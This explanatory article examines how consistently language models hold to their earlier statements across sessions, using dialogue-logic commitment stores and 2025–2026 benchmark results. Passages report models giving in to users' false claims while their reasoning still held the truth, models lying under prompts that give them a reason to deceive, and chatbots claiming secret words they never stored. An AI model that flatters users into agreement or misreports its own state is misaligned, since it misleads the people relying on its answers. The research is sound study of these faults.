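# Commitment ledgers and the self-consistency of language models across sessions

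## What a commitment ledger records and what it is meant to fix

A commitment ledger is a record of what a language model has asserted, chosen or promised. Software outside the model keeps the record, checks new statements against it, and adds the relevant entries to the model's input when the next question comes in. The ledger is meant to fix inconsistency across sessions, since a model can give a user one answer on Monday and the opposite answer on Friday, with no sign that anything has changed. Its central concept, commitment, comes from philosophers who study dialogue. Much of its design comes from truth maintenance systems, older AI programs that record the reasons for each belief and withdraw beliefs whose reasons fail.

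### Why a session starts empty

Training sets a model's numerical parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. The context does change from one answer to the next. It is all the text the model can read when it produces an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. A session, meaning one conversation or run, starts without the text of earlier sessions unless that text is added to its context.

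Even within a session, a model's continuity comes from outside the model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, so an application has to send the full conversation history with every request. An older page of the same documentation, *Messages examples*, adds that the earlier replies in that history need not have come from Claude, since a developer may write them and label them as Claude's.

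Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory for agents (models that plan and use tools over many steps), blame this statelessness for agents' trouble in staying logically consistent over long tasks. They write an agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the fixed parameters, $I$ for the instructions, $o_t$ for what the agent has just observed, and $m_t$ for what the software has retrieved from a memory store $M$. The formula includes $m_t$ but not $M$, so an entry in the store can affect the answer only if the software retrieves it.

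Text from an earlier session can reach a later one by three routes. The simplest is full replay, in which the application pastes the old transcripts before the new question. Replay loses nothing, but the transcripts keep growing and can exceed the context limit. A model given fifty old conversations must also find the relevant sentence and work out whether a later statement overrode it.

Search leaves the transcripts in storage and fetches only the passages that look relevant. Claude does this when a user asks about an earlier chat. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls this retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for fetching stored text and adding it to the context. When the developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools in September 2025, it listed one for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent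 ones by date. Many such systems rank passages by closeness of meaning, which is a poor guide to whether a statement still holds. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated information often remains close in meaning to the question it used to answer. A search may therefore return an old claim and miss its withdrawal.

The remaining option is a structured record, which stores separate items instead of running conversation. Anthropic's current memory feature is a loose example. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude writes short topic files during the chat, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. A commitment ledger is stricter. Each entry is usually a single claim with its source, time and status, so a program can compare entries.

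A structured ledger can leave out facts that the raw history contains, and one experiment gives an idea of how many. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall Isn't Enough*, built a system that turned constraints the user had confirmed into machine-checkable rules and held back any recommendation that broke one. On 360 synthetic cases, the system produced no failure that its checker could detect, but it issued a recommendation in only 49 to 60 percent of runs. It recovered 1.2 percent of the facts that were visible in the material but had never become rules, compared with 53 percent for a prompt containing the raw history.

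### Hamblin's commitment store

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed rules for orderly dialogue. To track whether a speaker had contradicted himself, he used a commitment store, a running list of the statements the speaker has made or accepted. A speaker who is required to stay consistent may add a statement only if it is consistent with those already in the store. *A dialogue model of belief* quotes the passage in which Hamblin calls the store "a kind of persona of beliefs" and says it need not match what the speaker really believes.

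*Editors' Introduction* (Walton and Johnson, 2011) defines a commitment as a proposition that an agent has gone on record as accepting. Because this record is public and belief is private, an agent can be committed to a proposition without believing it. A man who confesses to murder in a videotaped interview is committed to having done it. The tape proves that he made the commitment, but not that he believes it, since he may be shielding his brother. A language model's statements likewise bind it, in the sense that a user can hold them against it later.

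Programmers had their own reason to prefer commitments to beliefs. A rule might let a software agent tell another agent only what it believes, but *A dialogue model of belief* observes that a programmer may have no way to determine what the agent believes. It reports that many AI researchers moved to the commitment model for this reason. The advantage is even larger with language models, because people disagree about whether they have beliefs at all, and a ledger can be kept from the transcript alone without settling that question.

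The rules for keeping a store can be very short. In a system called CB, which follows Hamblin's pattern, a speaker adds S to their store by stating S and removes it by saying "no commitment S". If the other party shows that a further statement follows immediately from what the speaker has accepted, that statement also enters the speaker's store, even if the speaker never said it, and the speaker may not simply withdraw it.

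A commitment store can also contain a contradiction. In one of Hamblin's dialogue games, a participant may become committed to both S and not-S. The opponent can then demand "Resolve S", and the participant must give up one of the two. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes this move while summarising *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the book in which Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed Hamblin's idea. A main theme of the book is when a speaker may retract a statement. Constant retraction wrecks a discussion, because the other side has already built arguments on the earlier statement. But a person who never retracts, even against cogent arguments, is hardly a reasonable partner. Walton and Krabbe therefore let the rules for retraction vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment.

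Their distinction between assertions and concessions matters for a ledger. Someone who asserts a statement must defend it on request, while someone who concedes it only lets the other side use it as a premise. Language models often make concessions. For example, a user writes "assume the library is thread-safe", and the model proceeds on that assumption. Software that records this as an assertion will report a false contradiction if the model's later output conflicts with it.

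### Four kinds of entry

A ledger most obviously records assertions. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, calls the commitment behind an assertion dialectical, meaning that it concerns what is true. A practical commitment concerns what one party is to do for another. The same words can express either kind. For example, a stock quote may be a claim about the price, or it may bind the seller to sell at that price.

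Promises are practical commitments, and they fail differently from assertions because a model can break one without contradicting anything it has said. If a model promises not to change a program's public interface and then changes it, the software has to compare the recorded promise with what the model did. In Singh's logic, a commitment also stops being active once its condition is met, so a promise needs a status that changes when it is fulfilled. Two promises can conflict even when their wording doesn't. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, gives the example of Smith, whose commitments to his job and his family don't conflict until the day-care centre calls about his sick daughter during a negotiation.

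Unstated choices are harder to record. If a user asks a model to think of a number for a guessing game and the model replies only that it is ready, the transcript contains no number. Walton and Krabbe's category of dark-side commitments may not cover this case. These are commitments that other people can only infer from a speaker's background and behaviour, and that even the speaker may be unaware of, but Walton treats them as a definite set of propositions that exists somewhere. It is far from clear that such a set exists in a model that has printed only "ready". A ledger can record such a choice if the software makes the model write it down at the time.

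Commercial memory features mostly save facts about the user. Anthropic lists the user's role and projects, the people and places in the user's life, and preferences about communication and code. It does not list Claude's own earlier claims, though some may be saved under "project details". Tang and colleagues likewise check commitments against constraints the user has confirmed, not against the model's past statements.

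The model's self-consistency depends on its own assertions, choices and promises. Getting a fact about the user wrong is a different fault, so good results in personalisation are weak evidence about self-consistency. In practice, a single entry can mix information about the user with the model's own claims. A memory file might contain the sentence "The project uses library X, which is thread-safe", where the user supplied the first half and the model the second. An entry therefore needs provenance, a record of whether it came from the user, a tool, a document or the model itself.

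### Consistency and truth

A set of statements is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Nothing in the definition requires that any of them is true. Take these:

- All whales are fish.
- All fish lay eggs.
- All whales lay eggs.

The statements "All whales are fish", "All fish lay eggs" and "All whales lay eggs" are all false. Whales are mammals, and some fish, such as guppies, bear live young. Yet the three statements are consistent, and the last follows from the other two. Adding the true statement "Blue whales exist and lay no eggs" makes the set inconsistent, so a program that accepted new statements only when they were consistent with the old ones would reject the only true one.

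A contradiction shows that at least one of the statements involved is false, but not which one. The absence of a contradiction shows less, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time never contradicts itself. Hamblin acknowledged this limit. *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010) quotes his remark that an argument from accepted premises is good in one sense, and may or may not be good by the standard of truth.

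### A library, a design and a reversal

Suppose a programmer asks a model whether a software library is safe for concurrent use, meaning that several parts of a program can call it at the same time without corrupting each other's data. On Monday the model says it is. On Tuesday, in the same conversation, the model recommends a design in which all the program's worker threads share one copy of the library. The design is sound only if Monday's claim is true. On Friday, in a new session, the programmer asks again and the model says the library is not safe for concurrent use.

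Suppose also that, for now, the software writes entries but does not show them to the model. The ledger would then develop as follows.

| Entry | Content | Source | Rests on | After Monday | After Tuesday | After Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The library is safe for concurrent use | Model, Monday | No recorded reason | Active | Active | In conflict with 3 |
| 2 | Let all worker threads share one copy | Model, Tuesday | Entry 1 | – | Active | In doubt, because entry 1 is |
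| 3 | The library is not safe for concurrent use | Model, Friday | No recorded reason | – | – | In conflict with 1 |

Without the ledger, nothing links Friday's answer to the earlier ones. The programmer may have forgotten Monday's answer, and Tuesday's design stays in the code. A change of view can be justified. An engineer who learned on Friday that the library was unsafe should say so and then repair the design. The ledger is meant to make that repair possible by connecting Friday's statement to the earlier ones it undermines.

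The table doesn't show which statement is true. Friday's answer may be a correction or a mistake. If the library's makers released a new version on Thursday, both answers could be right, each for its own version, and the entries would lack only a version number.

If the software shows entry 1 to the model on Friday before it answers, the model may well repeat that the library is safe. This prevents an error if the library is safe, but if it is not, the model no longer makes its only correct statement of the week, and the programmer goes ahead with two assurances instead of one. The transcripts would look the same in both cases, and the number of contradictions would fall to zero, so counting contradictions cannot show whether the ledger makes the system more reliable or only more consistent.

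## How often language models contradict themselves

How often a model contradicts itself depends on which of its answers researchers compare. A model may answer almost identically when researchers ask it the same multiple-choice questions twice, and still abandon an answer after a few objections. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, notes that such faults show only when someone looks at several interactions together.

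Researchers mainly use six comparisons. The table applies each to the question of whether a software library is safe for concurrent use.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Same question in fresh sessions | "Is the library safe for concurrent use?" on Monday and again on Friday |
| Paraphrase | "Can several threads call the library at once without corrupting data?" |
| Negation and implication | "Is the library unsafe for concurrent use?" |
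| Short against long answers | A one-word verdict and a page of design advice |
| Challenge by the user | "Are you sure? I think it's unsafe." |
| Growing context | The same question after the model has read a long discussion of bugs |

All six compare things the model has said or done. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) instead uses guessing games to check whether the model changes a choice it never stated.

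### Chance variation between fresh sessions

A model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so the same question with the same context can get different answers. Suppose a model answers yes to some question 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time. Two fresh sessions disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, or the reverse:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

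If a model gives one answer to a question in 80% of independent sessions and a contradictory answer in the other 20%, nearly a third of session pairs will disagree, although neither the model nor the question has changed. The chance of at least one disagreement among $n$ sessions is $1 - 0.8^n - 0.2^n$, which rises with $n$ and reaches 0.67 for five sessions. Contradiction rates are therefore not directly comparable between studies that repeat a question a different number of times.

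Systematic dependence on context is a different fault. Suppose the same model answers yes 80 percent of the time by default, but only 20 percent of the time once the user has said that the library looks unsafe. A session with that remark and a session without it disagree with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. To distinguish this from chance, researchers have to ask the question many times with and without the remark and compare how often the model answers yes.

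The two faults also need different remedies. If the software queries the 80 percent model five times and takes the majority answer, that answer is yes 94 percent of the time, and two fresh sessions disagree in about 11 percent of cases instead of 32. But voting increases the effect of the user's remark. Disagreement between a session with the remark and one without it rises from 68 to 89 percent, because voting favors whichever answer is already more likely in each context.

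Models of 2026 mostly give consistent answers when a prompt is repeated. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports ten separate runs of 270 prompts about computer security. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of the prompts consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 92.2 percent. A prompt counted as consistent if its ten answers supported one another more than they conflicted, which is a fairly lenient criterion. Some differences between runs were omissions rather than contradictions. For example, two answers from Gemini 3.1 about Linux file permissions gave the same defaults, but only one added stricter settings for private data.

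Ordinary users may see more variation in a model's answers than researchers, most of whom query models through a programming interface instead of a chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares the two. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, the reasoning version of GPT 5.4 agreed with its earlier answers 95.9 percent of the time through the programming interface and 77.5 percent through the chat window. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 92.5 and 91.3 percent.

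People also change some of their answers when they retake a survey. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each played the same panel of 30 survey respondents 20 times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats, the models scored from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of them matched or beat the published figure of 0.78 for people who retake the survey. The models were playing roles, so these scores are little evidence of how consistent they are when they take positions in their own voice.

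Repeating the same question in fresh sessions comes closest to what happened with the library on Monday and Friday. It can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, and it doesn't show how the model will answer when the question is reworded.

### Rewording, negation and implication

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Each model always picked its most likely output, so the differences were not due to chance. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points, but results on individual questions varied much more. In the worst case, the most common verdict across the paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original wording for 23 percent of questions, and up to 47 percent of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

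The 47 percent figure is only a rough measure of contradiction because graders marked each answer to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This method counts an answer followed by "I don't know" as a conflict and misses pairs of incompatible wrong answers. A few of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since human checkers agreed that the paired questions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases.

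Some newer results suggest less inconsistency. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models across 262 reworded prompts. But this result is an average, and Faghih and colleagues show how an average can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, used one task to measure how much models' choices vary with repetition and with rewording. A model chose between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. By varying the sure payment and repeating each choice 50 times, they estimated the amount at which the model was indifferent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that amount had a standard deviation of 0.03 tokens across repeats and did not change under most rewordings. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was 0.31 tokens, and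 the amount moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw the eleven sure payments together or in separate contexts, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, both kinds of variation generally shrank. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this trend to newer models calculating the gamble's expected value, a method that does not apply to most questions people ask.

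This kind of consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) surrounded questions with text on the same topic that did not affect the correct answer. Across 26 models, the answers that changed least were more likely to be correct. This is only a tendency, and a model can repeat a common misconception however the question is worded.

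Negation is harder for language models than paraphrase. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One family starts from the premises that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining. Its questions include whether the ground is wet, whether it is not wet, and whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the basic questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3 percent of families. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, did so in 96.9 percent.

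Their score mixes error with contradiction, because a family counts as consistent only if every answer is correct. A model that got the basic question wrong and then gave four matching wrong answers would fail despite being consistent. For example, extra reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 92 to 20 percent of families on questions that depend on words such as "all" and "some", because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 questions. Those answers were too cautious, but declining to answer a question does not contradict another answer.

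A yes can also be ambiguous. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 60 points lower on questions beginning "Does it not follow that" than on other negated questions. But an English speaker who says yes to such a question usually means that it does follow, so software that compared only yes and no answers would record misunderstandings as contradictions.

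Tests of implication across a conversation are also hard to interpret because errors accumulate. *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026) tested older models on linked questions about physical systems, where, for example, calling a system chaotic rules out calling it random. GPT-4 answered 94.0 percent of single questions correctly, but got every turn right in only 69.4 percent of dialogues. Thomas notes that a model with an independent 92 percent chance of being right at each turn has a probability of $0.92^3 \approx 0.78$ of completing three turns without error, and $0.92^6 \approx 0.61$ of completing six. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain most of the drop, so measuring how often the model contradicted itself requires a separate count of incompatible answers.

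### Consistency checks and larger models

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a consistency check in *The MASK Benchmark* to help detect lying, which they define as making a statement that departs from what the model believes. To establish what each model believed, they asked it a neutral factual question three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They treated the shared answer as the model's belief if the answers agreed, and recorded no belief if the answers disagreed or the model did not know.

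Larger models passed these checks more often. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have beliefs. A simpler explanation is that larger models have learned more facts, and a model answers more consistently about facts it has learned. Chance also affects the results. If the three repeats are independent draws, a model that answers yes 80 percent of the time gives three matching answers with probability $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$, so it would appear to have a belief in about half of trials.

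Models' consistency under neutral questioning did not carry over to prompts that gave them a reason to deceive, such as a job writing publicity for a company. Under those prompts, larger models were no more honest, and the correlation between training compute and honesty score was about −0.6. The models dated from early 2025 or before, but it is still true that repeating a neutral question does not show what a model will say when something in the context favors a different answer.

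### Short and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether the values behind a model's short answers match those it prioritizes when it writes at length. For the short answers, models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must choose between disclosing her health status, which serves values including honesty and courage, and staying silent, which serves privacy and independence. They treated each choice as a contest between two teams of values, and used an algorithm designed for ranking video-game players to estimate the strength of 301 values.

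For the long answers, Nair and Wang told the model to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. The resulting ranking correlated only weakly with the one from the short answers. Models with alignment training, which adjusts a model to human preferences, were somewhat more consistent than the versions before it. Nair and Wang also drew ten long answers for each prompt to measure how much the ranking varied by chance. For most models the repeated rankings were significantly correlated, so the order of the arguments was not entirely random.

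The result is suggestive at best. All the models were small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The two methods also measure different things, since one has the model choose an action and the other has it order arguments. Even two measurements of the same stable preference will correlate weakly if they are imprecise. No two of the statements contradict each other. Still, the study gives a reason for caution about ledgers, because an entry taken from a one-word answer may be a poor guide to what the model writes in a long one.

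### Challenge by the user

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models that reason at length before they answer. Whenever a model got a multiple-choice question right, they gave it eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise, a claim that most people disagree, and a specific wrong answer.

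Claude 4.5 changed at least one answer in 347 of the 664 conversations it had begun correctly, or 52 percent. GPT-5.1 did so in 33 of 578, or about 6 percent. Yet Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, so initial accuracy and consistency are separate abilities. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most reliable way to make a model abandon a correct one, and claiming expertise was the least effective overall.

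To compare whole conversations, Li and colleagues used a weighted score:

$$f^\gamma(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i \gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer in round $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, a wrong answer in one round lowers the score more than wrong answers in all later rounds combined. All nine models except Claude 4.5 outperformed GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. When models abandoned a correct answer, they most often stayed wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to it. A program that compared only the first and last answers would miss these cases.

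A test with eight fixed challenges may understate the problem. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a persistently mistaken user and responded to each of the other model's replies, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro at first explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in at turn 12.

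| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The table covers 100 questions that each contain a false assumption. The rates include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which the model never stated the correct position. They can only rise from turn to turn, because each conversation ended the first time the model gave in. A constant 4 percent risk per turn would produce a rate of 64 percent after 25 turns, so a rising rate does not show that a model's resistance weakens. GPT-5.6 Terra gave in less readily later in the conversations. It gave in during the first five turns in 25 of 100 conversations, and during the last five turns in 7 of the 42 that remained.

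Where the researchers could read the model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the turns they analysed in which the model gave in. DeepSeek's reasoning about the stoplights described agreement as a lie. A contradiction in the transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the fact.

A model can shift its position on a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that the model's verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5 percent of 300 five-turn conversations. But many models began by saying that they had no personal opinions and then took the user's side. These models were inconsistent, but they did not make two opposed claims about the topic.

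### Drift as a conversation grows

Nobody has to argue with a model for its answers to move. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to do that filled their context with text, and then asked the same questions again. They write the change as

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \rightarrow p(y \mid x, c)$$

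where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\varnothing$ an empty context and $c$ the accumulated text. Since the parameters stay fixed, a new session without that text starts again from the original distribution.

In the talking conditions, two models debated a question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one dilemma, street artists wanted to perform without permits for amplified sound, and the model had to choose between letting them and enforcing the rules. In the reading conditions, the model either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the same material on the web. It then answered 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty. The researchers recorded which of two statements the model chose and, in the talking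 conditions, also its rating from 0 to 100.

| Model | Activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4 | Reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 | Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | Web research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's 54.7 percent rose to 72.7 percent under one-sided persuasion with factual arguments. Geng and colleagues picked dilemmas and requests on which models from different companies disagreed, and these are probably the positions that move most easily, so the 54.7 percent is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 changes its mind in general. Grok 4's 27.2 percent is arguably more worrying, because it comes from ordinary survey questions after the model read material that nobody had written to persuade it.

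Some answers would also have changed if the model had just been asked the same question again. This can't have been common for GPT-5's political answers, since only 1.7 percent changed after web research. It could have been common for the dilemmas, because a model almost evenly split between the options would often switch by chance.

The column of actions measures whether a model that states a new view also behaves differently. In some tests the researchers described a situation and asked the model what it would do. In others they gave it software tools and a task. In the immigration test, the model worked at a simulated border checkpoint, where it could list applicants, inspect their files, and approve or deny entry. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which political position the action implied.

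The models' actions also changed, but not at the same rate as their stated views. In debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its statements, and GPT-5 did the opposite. Under persuasion, stated views shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Some actions are weak evidence of a view. At the checkpoint, for example, one model turned away an applicant whose file contained no documents. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official who opposed them might have done the same.

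It is unclear what in the text causes the drift. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest to each topic, Grok 4's answers still shifted in 90 percent of cases after conservative texts, which suggests that the texts' general framing has an effect. But those 200 sentences alone produced a shift just as often. The researchers asked their questions immediately after each activity, so they did not test whether any of the shift persists when a memory feature carries a summary into the next session.

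### Contradiction and justified change of mind

Most of these tests would count a model as unstable even if it had a good reason to revise its answer. Researchers who study how models respond to challenges have begun to separate good changes from bad by checking whether the answers are correct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from right to wrong regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. Given space to reason, a model can respond even to an uninformative objection by checking its work and correcting itself.

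To judge whether a model was justified in changing its answer, it is better to check whether something relevant entered the context between the two answers than whether the new answer is correct. A model that switches to the right answer because the user insisted on it would have switched to a wrong one just as readily. Some of the challenges in *Don't Blame The Preferences* include invented evidence, and a model that gives way to a convincing but fake citation has at least responded to a reason. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes a similar distinction for human users between revision, which is a response to evidence, and drift, which comes from the other party's nudging.

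By that test, the model's reversal about the library is justified if Friday's context included a bug report or a new version number. If the context included nothing new, the reversal came from chance variation or the wording of the question. The pair of answers looks the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a record of the model's context as well as its answers.

### The gap in cross-session measurement

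Very few studies directly measure whether a 2026 model stays consistent with its earlier statements over a series of connected sessions. The repeated runs described above are fresh sessions, so they show how much a model's answers vary when it has no earlier text to draw on. The tests of challenge and drift follow a model as text builds up, but only within a single conversation. Neither matches the situation of a person who returns to an assistant with a memory feature, which carries over only some of the earlier text.

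*BeliefShift* comes closest in form to a test of self-consistency across sessions, with 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each on health, politics, personal values and product preferences. But Myakala and colleagues built it to test whether a model keeps track of the user's changing beliefs, and the models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. An equivalent test of self-consistency would record the model's own claims, choices and promises, return to them days later with the memory feature on and off, and repeat each question often enough to account for chance variation. Without such a test on current models, any estimate of how often they contradict themselves from week to week is extrapolated from single questions or single conversations.

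## Why a model cannot keep a choice it has not written down

In one version of the guessing game, a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the model replies only "DONE". A person who played along would have a number in mind. But the model's reply would have been the same for any number, so nothing in the conversation determines which one it picked, or whether it picked one. When the user later asks for the number, the model names one that it may have only just chosen.

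The same thing can happen in ordinary work. A model might tell a programmer that it has settled on a design for sharing the library between threads, then ask three questions before describing it. If the answers lead it to describe a different design than it would have at the start, the transcript contains no contradiction.

### Deferred commitment

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, calls the error of taking a later report of a choice as proof that the model had already made it "deferred commitment". The argument starts from the fact that a model with fixed parameters computes its internal state from the text it has processed. If we run the guessing game a hundred times and the model always picks its most likely output until the final question, all hundred conversations contain the same text up to that question, so the model's state is the same in all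 of them. If the model then draws its final answer at random, it may say 7 in one run and 3 in another. That difference can't have arisen when the model said "DONE", because the runs were still identical then.

The model may still favor 7 in every run, but that is a bias common to all the runs rather than a choice made in one of them.

Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with a list of ten numbered options, and found that they could keep a choice reliably once it was in their context. When the prompt only told the models to choose an option secretly, their later answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt also said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave option 8 about 99.9 percent of the probability. In another condition, a model drew a choice at random and the software added it to the conversation history. The model's later answers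 followed that choice in about 99 percent of cases.

The same error can occur with reasons. When asked why it chose an option, a model produces an explanation that fits whatever choice the text now contains. If the software dates both a design choice and its reason to Monday, but took the reason from an explanation the model gave on Friday, the ledger entry has the wrong date for the reason and possibly the wrong reason.

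Some unstated answers are stable, though. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers have an even sum, and made it write several lines before answering. At each point they compared the model's probabilities of continuing with "yes" and with "no". On average, this preference settled on the eventual answer 17 to 31 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model stated it. The model can work out such an answer again from the question, but it cannot recover a lost secret number this way, because nothing in the text determines it.

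### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this observation into a theorem. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows one blank per letter. The other player guesses letters, and the host says where each one occurs. Let $x_t$ be the player's message in round $t$, $y_t$ the host's reply, and $H_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t, y_t)$ the public history. The theorem uses three definitions:

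- A **public-only chat agent** bases each reply only on the public history and the new message, so $y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$.
- An agent has **hidden-state consistency** if there is one fixed secret $s$ for which all its replies are correct, so $y_t = \mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$ in every round, where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for the rules of the game.
- An agent satisfies **public underdetermination** if, until the rules of the game settle the secret, the history remains compatible with at least one other secret.

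The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. The proof needs only two candidate words, for example GALAXY and JUNGLE:

1. The host announces a six-letter word and prints six blanks. Both words fit this history.
2. The player asks whether the word contains an A. The rules require "yes, in positions 2 and 4" if the secret is GALAXY and "no" if it is JUNGLE.
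3. A public-only agent draws its reply from $\pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$. The secret does not appear in this expression, so the distribution is the same in both games.
4. Consistency requires the agent to say yes with certainty in the GALAXY game and no with certainty in the JUNGLE game. A single distribution can't do both.
5. The agent could avoid the problem by printing something that rules out one of the words, but that would give up the secrecy that public underdetermination protects.

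Random replies don't help. If the agent says yes with probability $p$, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ in the GALAXY game and $p$ in the JUNGLE game, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

The theorem is a little too strong as stated. An agent that picks "planet" in every game satisfies both definitions, because its replies fit one fixed word and the player can't tell from the history which word it is. The proof doesn't cover this agent, because it compares two games with the same history but different secrets, and this agent's secret is always the same. Such habits are common. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and Qwen3 235B leaned towards "apple". A public-only agent still can't make a fresh choice for each game and then keep it.

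The agent can, however, avoid visible contradictions as long as each answer leaves at least one word that fits all the answers so far. The answers then gradually determine the word, instead of following from a word chosen at the start.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tested three commercial chatbots, and one of them, Gemini 3, behaved almost as the proof describes. A summary of its hidden reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY as its secret word in the first turn. When the user asked about the letter A, the summary for that turn gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini told the user that there was no A. Gemini had made its choice only in reasoning that the next turn did not include.

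ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have a word and answered the question about the A. All three chatbots later admitted that they had no stored word. These admissions are weak evidence because they were also made after the fact, in reply to a request to "please admit" it. Gemini's two summaries are better evidence because each was written during the turn it describes. Gemini also offered to restart the game and print a hash of its word, a short code computed from the letters. The hash would let the user check at the end whether the word had changed, but it wouldn't help Gemini remember the word, because the word can't be read directly from the hash.

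### The forked-dialogue test

A player who sees only one finished game can't tell whether the host changed the secret word halfway if the final word fits every answer. Baldelli and colleagues therefore copied each conversation after four turns and continued the copies separately. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing the revealed word and four others that fit all the clues. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not already printed the secret.

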